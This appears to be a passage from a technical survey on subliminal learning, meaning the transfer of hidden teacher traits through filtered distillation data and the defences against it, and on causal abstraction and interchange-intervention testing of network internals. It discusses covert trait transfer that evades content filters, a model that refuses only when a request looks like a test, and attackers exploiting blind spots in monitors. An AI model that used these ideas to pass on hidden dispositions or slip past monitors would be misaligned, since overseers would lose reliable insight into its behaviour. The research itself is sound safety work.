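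Tang and colleagues reached the same general conclusion with Pythia, though the details differ. The trait transferred when they used full fine-tuning with SGD on only 10,000 lists, repeated 20 times, but not when they used full fine-tuning with AdamW, a version of Adam, at any of eight learning rates. The students that acquired the trait also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. So transfer doesn't require LoRA or an adaptive optimiser, but how much data a student needs without them evidently depends on the model and the teacher.

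A more restricted student picks up more of a trait it was never meant to learn. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because a preference is a simple change that makes all the teacher's lists slightly more probable, whereas memorising the lists one by one takes more capacity. A student with little capacity, or with too many lists to memorise, would therefore tend towards the simple change. Consistent with this, they found that a rank-256 student trained with penalties on large weight changes acquired about as much of the trait as a rank-8 student trained without them. Their figures are close to the maximum for each setting, because they report results at the learning rate where the student expressed the trait most strongly. Even so, a developer who uses low ranks or penalties to limit the side effects of fine-tuning may increase the transfer of unintended traits.

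### Students that start from different weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. This result and the theorem suggested that transfer might require shared starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this idea with far more runs than anyone before. They used base models, which only continue text, so they could measure the probability of the target animal after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". They compared each student with a control trained in the same way on numbers from a model without the preference.

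The Pythia family includes versions that differ only in the order of their training data, and others that supposedly differ only in their starting weights. The second group turned out to share the original's starting weights after all, so the team trained new models to replace them. The researchers then counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did:

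| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
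| OLMo, same start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The 19% share is larger than chance would explain. It represents 5,010 runs, and if the teacher's preference had made no difference, the count would have exceeded 586 only one time in twenty. Transfer therefore doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, and some occurs even between different architectures.

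The medians leave out every run that failed to beat all the controls. For Pythia models that share only their design and training text, that is 81% of runs, so the typical effect is smaller than 0.8 points. A gain of 0.8 points can still be large in relative terms, because the starting probabilities were low, between 0.11% and 1.24% in the Pythia models with 160 million parameters. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text.

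In Pythia, a shared start strengthened transfer among pairs with different data orders, raising the share of successful runs from 19% to 47% and the median gain from 0.8 to 6.0 points. In OLMo, however, pairs with the same start but different training text did no better than pairs that shared neither, and the large difference came from using the same model as both teacher and student. Perhaps training on different text makes two networks so different that their shared start no longer matters much, though the experiments can't confirm this.

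A model's abilities as a teacher and as a student also turned out to be separate. Tang and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia models from many points in their original training, using each as both teacher and student. Some were better in one role than in the other. A simple formula that multiplied a teacher score by a student score, with a correction for how close the two were in training, explained 95–98% of the variation. A model that fails to pass a trait to a copy of itself may therefore still pass it to another model.

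Preferences passed between different models more readily in on-policy distillation, in 26 of 30 pairs. But the training signal in that method includes the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In one variant, when the researchers excluded those names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

Some reports of transfer between model families can be explained by signs of the trait that remained in the filtered data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such transfer can occur when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In the best-known case, the teacher answered everyday requests, and the researchers deleted every answer that an AI judge connected with the trait. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers.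 Because the filter had failed in those cases, they are poor evidence that meaningless data can carry a trait from one family to another.

### What filtering by meaning leaves in

Filtering training data by meaning removes whatever a reader would recognise as a sign of the trait. Number lists contain no such signs, so the filter can work perfectly and the trait can still transfer. The filtered lists still contain low-level differences caused by the trait. The teacher writes some numbers slightly more often than it would have without the trait, or its output differs at a few positions. These differences depend on the teacher's weights and activations, and the student is trained to reproduce them.

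This complicates the idea that outputs are a single level of description. Two teachers that both write "random three-digit numbers" can produce outputs with the same meaning but different exact probabilities. Distillation trains the student on those probabilities, or on samples from them, so a developer who controls only the meaning of the data hasn't determined what the student will copy. The data alone don't determine it either, since the same lists give one student a strong preference and another almost none, depending on the student's starting weights, the rank of the correction and the number of lists.

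Starting a student from random weights gives only partial protection against its picking up a teacher's hidden tendencies through subliminal learning. In the Pythia experiments, random starting weights removed most of the effect, which fits the earlier results on unlearning, but not all of it.

This kind of copying is imprecise. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 such tests, each with 30 possible answers, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 56.4% of the tests, an answer from the same group did, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. The teacher's trait still gained the most in about a quarter of tests, against the one in 30 expected by chance. All the teachers and students were open models that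 started from the same checkpoint, and the traits were simple preferences, so it is unclear whether a disposition such as dishonesty would also spread to related dispositions. If it did, an auditor who tested the student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Most defences require the developer to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues, for example, penalised their student for moving too far in the direction of a known trait, which cut its misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, from October 2026, offers a method for unknown traits. Egan and colleagues have the suspect teacher write several datasets for unrelated tasks, and they then fine-tune the same base model separately on each. Fine-tuning on dataset $j$ changes the weights by $\Delta_j$. The skills in these changes should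 vary greatly between tasks, but the trait should be present in all of them to about the same extent.

To find it, they compute the average change $\bar\Delta$ and the matrix $S$ of how the changes vary around that average, and take the direction of

$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

Dividing the average weight change by its variance favours consistent changes over large ones. Suppose that three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of some skill. The average change is five times as large for the skill as for the trait, but the variances are 6 for the skill and 0.02 for the trait. The trait therefore scores 50 and the skill about 0.8.

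The developer can then exaggerate the model's change in the recovered direction and see which topics appear in its output. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, models with the exaggerated change mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the change in that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a different method that identifies the trait from the student's low-rank correction and the base model's word directions, without the training data.

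Egan and colleagues prove that their method finds the trait if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill is, and if its strength doesn't vary with the use of any skill. But the method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. A harmless habit, such as a way of formatting answers, could also be just as consistent as a dangerous one. The method needs a teacher that can still produce new datasets, so someone who has only downloaded a finished student can't use it.

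They argue that a trait that transfers inconsistently is not a great worry because students won't reliably inherit it, but this seems too optimistic. A trait that transfers only through computer code would look inconsistent across seven varied tasks, yet it would matter a great deal in a student used mainly to write code. The published tests don't settle this because they cover only animal preferences in one seven-billion-parameter model.

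## Causal abstraction as a test of inner workings

Two networks can give the same outputs and still differ in how fast they relearn a skill or in what they pass on to a student network. Comparing their weights would show that they differ, but this comparison is usually too strict, because networks that work in the same way can have completely different weights. Causal abstraction tests a network at a level between outputs and weights. A researcher writes down a simple description of the steps the network might take, changes something inside the network, and checks whether the description predicts the effect.

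### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a rule that gives the variable's value in terms of the others. A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights are part of the mechanisms. A few lines of arithmetic also fit the definition, so the same mathematics covers both a network and a simple account of what the network does.

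Suppose that two tiny networks each add three whole numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

| | Internal unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First network | $u = a + b$ | $u + c$ |
| Second network | $v = b + c$ | $a + v$ |

Both output $a+b+c$ for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. The description to test is that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first. Its causal model has an intermediate variable $P = a + b$ and an output $O = P + c$.

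An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and lets everything that depends on the variable change accordingly. For the input (1, 2, 3), $u$ is normally 3 and the first network outputs 6. Setting $u$ to 9 changes the output to 12. A complete list of the network's inputs and outputs would not contain this fact. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), having a particular causal structure just means that a number of such "what if" statements are true.

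### Two routes to the same answer

To compare a network with a description, a researcher needs an alignment map. The map matches each variable in the description with parts of the network and translates between their values. For the first network, the obvious map matches $u$ with $P$ and leaves the value unchanged. If $u$ stored twice the sum, the map would halve the stored value.

Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the description, let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the description, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. If both take the same inputs, $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ when

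$$\tau\big(L_i(x)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ on an agreed list. Here $L_i(x)$ stands for all the values in the network after the intervention. On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then carries it out in the description. Both routes have to end in the same place.

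This condition goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which uses the history of cholesterol research to show how the condition can fail. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some studies found that raising it was harmful and others that it was protective. By the current consensus, one kind of cholesterol (LDL) raises the risk and another (HDL) lowers it. A diet can raise the total through either kind, so "raise total cholesterol" has no definite effect, and a model that includes only the total can't be an abstraction of one that separates the two.

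Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that the original definition let the researcher choose $\omega$ independently of $\tau$, so a convenient choice could hide important differences between two models. In their stricter version, $\tau$ determines $\omega$. They expected the most useful case to be "constructive" abstraction, in which each variable of the description corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables.

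In neural networks, however, one unit often contributes to several concepts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore extended the theory to variables spread over the same units. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is still no consensus on which of several closely related definitions of causal abstraction suits which situation.

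The agreed list of interventions matters as much as the map. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, where a campaign can air one or both of two advertisements. A description that gives only each group's total vote works well if the advertisements are all that anyone can change. If someone could change a single person's vote, it would be unclear how to make the matching change in the description.

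### Swapping a value between two runs

Setting an internal unit to an arbitrary number might put the network in a state that no input produces. An interchange intervention avoids this for the variable it changes. The researcher runs the network on a base input but gives the variable the value it had on a source input, then repeats the procedure on the description.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. In the description, $P$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so the predicted output after the swap is $9 + 3 = 12$. In the first network, $u$ becomes 9 and the output is 12, as predicted. In the second network, $v$ becomes 12 and the output is $1 + 12 = 13$, so the description is wrong about that network. The rival description, in which the network adds $b$ and $c$ first, predicts 13, so it passes this test in the second network and fails it in the first.

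Translating $v$ differently wouldn't help. On the source input, $v = 12$ would have to mean $P = 9$, but $v$ is also 12 for the input (1, 4, 8), where $a+b$ is 5. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction fails whenever one internal state would have to stand for two different values.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the prediction:

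$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{number of swaps}}$$

For four swaps in the two adding networks, the results are:

| Base | Source | Prediction | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (5, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| (4, 5, 7) | (1, 2, 3) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

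The first network has an IIA of 100% and the second 25%. The second network's one success is a coincidence that happens whenever $a - c$ is the same for the base and the source. If the researcher draws both inputs at random, using numbers from 1 to 10, this happens only 6.7% of the time. But a researcher who happened to use sources like (4, 5, 6) would see a perfect score for a false description.

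Some swaps test very little. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note. If the description predicts that a swap will leave the answer unchanged, a unit that has no effect on the output will pass. For this reason, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) concentrates on pairs of inputs for which the swap changes the output. IIA is also weaker than the full condition because it compares only the final outputs, not the other variables.

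### Directions instead of single units

In a trained network there may be no single unit that holds $a+b$. Suppose a third network has two units,

$$h_1 = 0.8(a+b) - 0.6c, \qquad h_2 = 0.6(a+b) + 0.8c,$$

and outputs $0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which again equals $a+b+c$. The sum $a+b$ is there, but only as the combination $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$. Geometrically, it is the network's position along the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the plane of the two activations. With the same base and source as before, only a swap along that direction gives the predicted 12:

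| Values from the source | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| $h_1$ | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.48 |
| $h_2$ | 0.6 | 11.0 | 15.52 |
| Both units | 3.0 | 11.0 | 16 |
| Position along (0.8, 0.6) | 5.4 | 7.8 | 12 |

In general, if the rows of a matrix $R$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

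*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same operation as rotating both sets of activations, swapping part of them and rotating back.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions by adjusting $R$ with gradient descent, while the network's weights stay fixed, so that the network's outputs after swaps match the description's predictions as closely as possible. Earlier work tested groups of units one by one, which takes too long in a large network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. On both tasks, DAS did at least as well as the best alignment with whole units, and in one experiment it reached an IIA of 100%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) then applied DAS to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

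The adding example also exists in a real language model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. At each of the model's 12 layers, they used DAS to search 4,608 activations for 256 directions that carried a given quantity. They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11.

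In between, each of the three orders of addition was at best partly accurate. Adding the first two numbers first fitted best, perhaps because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. The real network apparently matches neither of the toy networks and holds different partial results for different inputs.

One description did have an IIA of 100% at every layer. In it, the network adds all three numbers in a single step, so the only internal variable is the answer. Any network that adds correctly will match this description if the researcher swaps everything in a layer that affects the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, and it shows that an IIA means little unless one knows how much the description specifies about the network's inner workings.

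### Average error and worst-case error

Descriptions of real systems are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) cites the ideal gas law, which is slightly wrong about every real gas but still extremely useful. To measure how wrong a description is, a researcher has to choose a distance between the predicted and actual results, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a way to combine the distances into one number. The paper takes the largest distance over all the interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead averages over them, counting each wrong output as one error, however far off it is.

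Geiger and colleagues illustrate average error with a model of addition that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 and 25 it gives $10 + 20 = 30$, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model's average error is 4.5 and its worst is 10.

The gap between the average and the worst case can be much larger. Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ run from 1 to 20, and a network works like the first one unless $c = 20$. When $c = 20$, it ignores $u$ and adds all three numbers by a separate route. If researchers choose inputs at random, the description "adds $a$ and $b$ first" has an IIA of about 95%. The average error is about 0.5, but the worst is 38. The errors are concentrated on base inputs with $c = 20$, where the description is right only about 3% of the time, and then only by coincidence.

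This could be serious in a network with a safety-relevant variable in place of $a+b$. Somebody might monitor $u$ to track what the network is doing because of the 95% score. The monitor would be useless for an entire class of inputs, and an attacker could choose inputs from that class. A network that failed on a random 5% of swaps would have the same IIA but would be much harder to exploit.

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a description with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading, which the score alone doesn't show. They propose using different descriptions for different inputs, and the trivial one where nothing else fits. In an experiment on logical formulas with 64 possible inputs, no single description was perfectly accurate on much more than half of them, but one combination was perfectly accurate on 88%. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80%, every candidate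 covered all the inputs, so that threshold was too low to distinguish between them. This is not very surprising when the only possible outputs are true and false.

Their method improves on a bare average because it shows where a description fails. But it returns a list of inputs, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

### How many swaps to test

The adding networks are small enough for a researcher to try every swap. For a large network, the researcher can only sample, and the resulting IIA is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as a problem of ordinary statistics. The researcher first states which inputs $X$ and which interventions $I$ the claim is about, and with what probabilities. Fidelity is then

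$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,I}[Z],$$

where $Z$ is the disagreement between network and description on one test, from 0 to 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, this means about 2,050 swaps for a margin of three percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of one.

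Researchers often don't decide in advance how many swaps to test. They look at the results after 100 swaps, then after 500, and stop when the score looks good, which makes them more likely to report a score that is high by chance. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the results are checked. The simplest version has a margin of 4.6 points after 5,000 tests, compared with 1.9 for an interval that is valid for only one check. A version that accounts for how much the results vary needs far fewer tests when a description is nearly always right. In one case it confirmed a fidelity of at least 90% after 64 tests, while the simplest version needed 1,141.

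Asiaee's experiments also show how much the score depends on the choice of interventions. They used a network that recognises handwritten digits and compared it with simplified versions that kept 256 units, or 256 combinations of units, from a layer of 512. Each swap took some of these values from a second image. The only difference between the columns below is the probability of swapping each value:

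| How the simplified version was made | Fidelity, 10% swapped | Fidelity, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Neither column alone is the right measure of the simplified network's fidelity. When half of the values come from another image, the layer is in a state that probably no single image would produce, so a low score may partly reflect how networks behave in unusual states. But mild swaps may be too easy a test.

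A researcher who sees some failures may want to look for more of the same kind. Asiaee allows this by weighting each test by its probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the new one, so that the weighted average still estimates the original fidelity. However, guiding the search by earlier failures didn't reduce the median number of tests. Confirming a fidelity of at least 90% took 3,800 tests with guided search and 1,217 with random sampling. Showing that a poor description fell below 70% took 118 with guided search and 88 with random sampling. Nearly half of all random swaps failed in that second experiment, so failures were easy to find without guidance. Guided search might do better when failures are rare, which is when researchers would need it most.

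None of this shows whether the researcher chose the right description or interventions. As Asiaee says, the method is for estimating a quantity reliably, not for testing whether that quantity captures the network's real causal structure.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers intervened on networks long before most of them thought in terms of causal abstraction. The oldest method is ablation: they disable a part and see what goes wrong, much as neurologists learn from brain injuries. They can set the part's activations to zero, to an average or to random noise. The experiment that removed attention heads from GPT-2 and its distilled student was an ablation.

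Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation also tests a causal model, but a very simple one with an input, an output and a switch for whether the part is working. In the adding example with input (1, 2, 3), setting $u$ to zero makes the first network output 3, and setting $v$ to zero makes the second output 1. Both answers are wrong, so an ablation study would correctly show that each network needs its unit. It wouldn't reveal that one unit holds $a+b$ and the other $b+c$. A researcher could also check whether the first network's output is exactly 3, as the description predicts for $P = 0$. But two positive numbers never add up to zero, so this would test the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

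Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, which usually makes it an interchange intervention, although researchers use the term loosely. The difference is in what they compare. A patching study typically asks how much of the source's result the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched result} - \text{base result}}{\text{source result} - \text{base result}}$$

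In the adding example, the base result is 6 and the source result is 16. Copying $u$ in the first network gives a recovery of 0.6, and copying $v$ in the second gives 0.7. Both units clearly matter, but we can't tell from these scores what either one represents. Causal abstraction instead requires predicting the exact result.

Recovery can still be very informative about where a computation takes place. For GPT-2's task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, Asiaee found that restoring three of the network's 144 attention heads recovered an average of 96.4% of the difference between the two runs, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%.

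Causal scrubbing is closer to a test of a full description. It replaces an activation with one from another input on which the description's variable has the same value, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. For instance, $a+b$ is 3 for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 9). After the replacement, the first network still outputs 6, but the second outputs 11. Here scrubbing exposes the false description just as well as an interchange intervention does. But Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the description only to choose the inputs and never intervenes on the description itself.

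### What a match adds and what it leaves open

A behavioural match covers only what a network does when nobody interferes with it. Causal abstraction covers this too, as long as the agreed tests include running the network normally, but it also covers what happens when somebody changes the network's internal variables. Researchers can therefore use it to test why a network behaves as it does. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request only because the request looks like a test. A researcher who had found the variable for "this looks like a test" could set it to its value for an ordinary request and see whether the model still refuses. Finding the variable is difficult, however, and several incompatible descriptions may pass the same tests.

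Two networks can match the same description perfectly and still differ in the details it leaves out. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment map combines three steps that remove detail: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and treating some different values as the same. The description "adds $a$ and $b$ first" fits both a network that works out $a+b$ digit by digit and one that looks it up in a table. It also omits any unit that doesn't influence the answer, including one left over from a skill that the network no longer shows.

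These details can affect how a network responds to training. Suppose the first network computes $u = w_1(a+b)$ and outputs $w_2u + c$. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, it is the network from the beginning. With $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$, it stores a number 100 times as large and then shrinks it again. If the alignment map divides by 100, this second version also matches the description with an IIA of 100%. We then train both versions for one step to output 7 instead of 6 for the input (1, 2, 3), using the squared-error loss from the earlier two-weight example and a learning rate of 0.01. The first version's output rises to 6.18, while the second's rises to about 906.

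Someone who needs a copy to respond to training as the original does would therefore have to include the sizes of the weights in the description. Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter definition that requires somewhat more detail. The description must not only predict the effects of interventions correctly, but each of its mechanisms must also correspond to a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the network. They leave open how often typical abstractions would meet this definition.

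## Why too many descriptions can pass the test of causal abstraction

Whether a description passes the test of causal abstraction depends on the alignment map, which the researcher chooses. If that choice is free enough, almost any description of almost any network can pass. Philosophers ran into the same problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

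### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument:

1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.
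2. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Call its conditions in the seven minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$.
3. Let A stand for "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B for "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$".
4. Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

The same argument works for other objects and automata, so if running the right program were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam also argued that an object implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as it does. If so, a theory that ties the mind to internal organisation would be no different from one that ties it to behaviour.

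Chalmers replies that the mapping must support counterfactuals. An automaton's rules cover every state, including those it doesn't enter on a given occasion, while Putnam's mapping covers a single seven-minute history. If the weather had been different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that the mapping doesn't include.

Chalmers goes on to show that this requirement is weaker than it looks. Imagine a machine that records every number it receives and always outputs zero. A second machine works out whether each number is prime, then outputs zero too. For each possible record, someone can calculate which state the second machine would be in after those inputs, and map the record to that state. A dial with enough settings can stand in for any states that no input leads to. The first machine now counts as testing for primes, even though whoever made the map did all the arithmetic.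 The counterfactuals hold too, since different inputs would have left a different record.

Chalmers's remedy is to use descriptions with several variables and require each variable to correspond to a separate region of the system. The system must also do what the description predicts when one region is in the state it had in one history and another region is in the state it had in a second history, a requirement that a simple input record fails.

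The definition still has a loophole for a system in which every part records the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, such a system would grow about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger in 100 steps, so nobody will ever encounter one, but Chalmers still thinks a better definition would exclude it. The parts must also be independent in some sense, because the extra structure is lost if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system can define them. Chalmers allows that a weaker condition than requiring separate regions might be enough, since a computer with virtual memory can keep the same variable in different places at different times.

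### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers had good reason to stop requiring that each quantity occupy a separate region of a neural network, because a trained network often spreads one quantity over many units. Instead, they transform a layer's activations into new coordinates and require only that different quantities use separate coordinates. In distributed alignment search, the transformation is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible transformation of each layer.

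They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that does the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- For each layer and each output, some setting of the layer's activations leads to that output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
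- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, in which every swapped-in value comes from some actual input. Its assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second one.

The proof works because the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. For example, one task is to complete "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

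1. Each sentence produces a different pattern of activations in the middle layer, even if the weights are random. A flexible enough map can therefore work out which sentence the network has read.
2. The map finds the giver in that sentence and records "first" or "second" in one of the new coordinates. The others keep the rest of the information, including the names.
3. The researcher replaces "second" with "first", taken from another sentence. The coordinates now describe a sentence in which Ann is the giver.
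4. The map turns the coordinates back into activations. This combination never occurs in a normal run, so the map is free to choose any unused pattern, and it uses one from which the rest of the network outputs "Bob".

The network contributes only a distinct pattern for each sentence and an output that depends on that pattern. The map identifies the giver and finds activations that produce the required name, much as the mapping from input records tested for primes. The fifth assumption is necessary because, if the researcher swaps nothing, the map and its reverse cancel out and the network's output is unchanged.

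Sutter and colleagues found close matches even when the network couldn't do the sentence-completion task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With flexible maps, which were small reversible networks, models of every size matched the algorithm almost perfectly while their weights were still random. The two smallest models matched it less well after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer flexible map gave a near-perfect match at every stage. A linear map came close to this only once the model was fully trained.

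The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In a second task, small networks had to determine whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. One candidate algorithm copied the first object before computing the answer. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the flexible map was too small.

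Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. A similar problem affects copies, because if any reversible map is allowed, any copy that performs the task correctly also "runs the same algorithm" as the original, and saying so adds nothing to saying that their behaviour matches. But researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses and stores non-linearly.

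### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Several explanations can fit a network even when the maps are very simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability leave only one explanation of a network, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their question comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions leave only one possible value for it.

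Their first network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one search, they looked for circuits that do the task without the rest of the network, then interpreted each unit as a logic gate. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that match its variables.

| What they looked for | Number found |
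|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| Matches with an IIA of 100%, for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

They had listed 56 formulas for XOR but tried only two of them on this network, and both fitted perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

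These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units. A network with backup parts may run an algorithm in several places, and it could even run two algorithms side by side. But we can't tell from a perfect IIA whether the network runs both algorithms or one of the two descriptions is false.

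### Linear maps and separate parts

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and mix the activations but can't identify a sentence and look up a suitable response. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But the score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may "learn the task" to some extent.

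Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, explain how a linear map can produce a false match. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a unit that records whether the subject is male or female and connects to nothing later in the network, so the model's outputs stay the same. But a linear map can combine this unused unit with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping a man for a woman then changes "is" to "are", and the model seems to choose its verbs by gender. They call such a combination a parasite feature, and their experiments with linear maps found such features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

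The second adding network from the previous section can show the same effect. It works out $v = b + c$ and outputs $a + v$, so the description "adds $a$ and $b$ first" was false of it and failed the test. Now add an idle unit $w = b$ that doesn't affect the output, and use the new coordinates

$$P = a + w, \qquad Q = v - w, \qquad w.$$

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the values are $a = 1$, $v = 5$ and $w = 2$, so $P = 3$ and $Q = 3$. The swap replaces this $P$ with the value from the source (4, 5, 7), which is 9. Translating back gives $a = P - w = 7$ and $v = Q + w = 5$, so the output is 12, as the false description predicts. Its predictions are correct for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network adds $b$ and $c$ first.

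Allowing only rotations doesn't reliably prevent this. In the example, a rotation would give 9 instead of 12. But if the idle unit stored $10b$ instead of $b$, a rotation would give 11.94, which rounds to the predicted answer.

A linear restriction could also be too strict. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear way. They add that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, so for those models the restriction may not exclude much.

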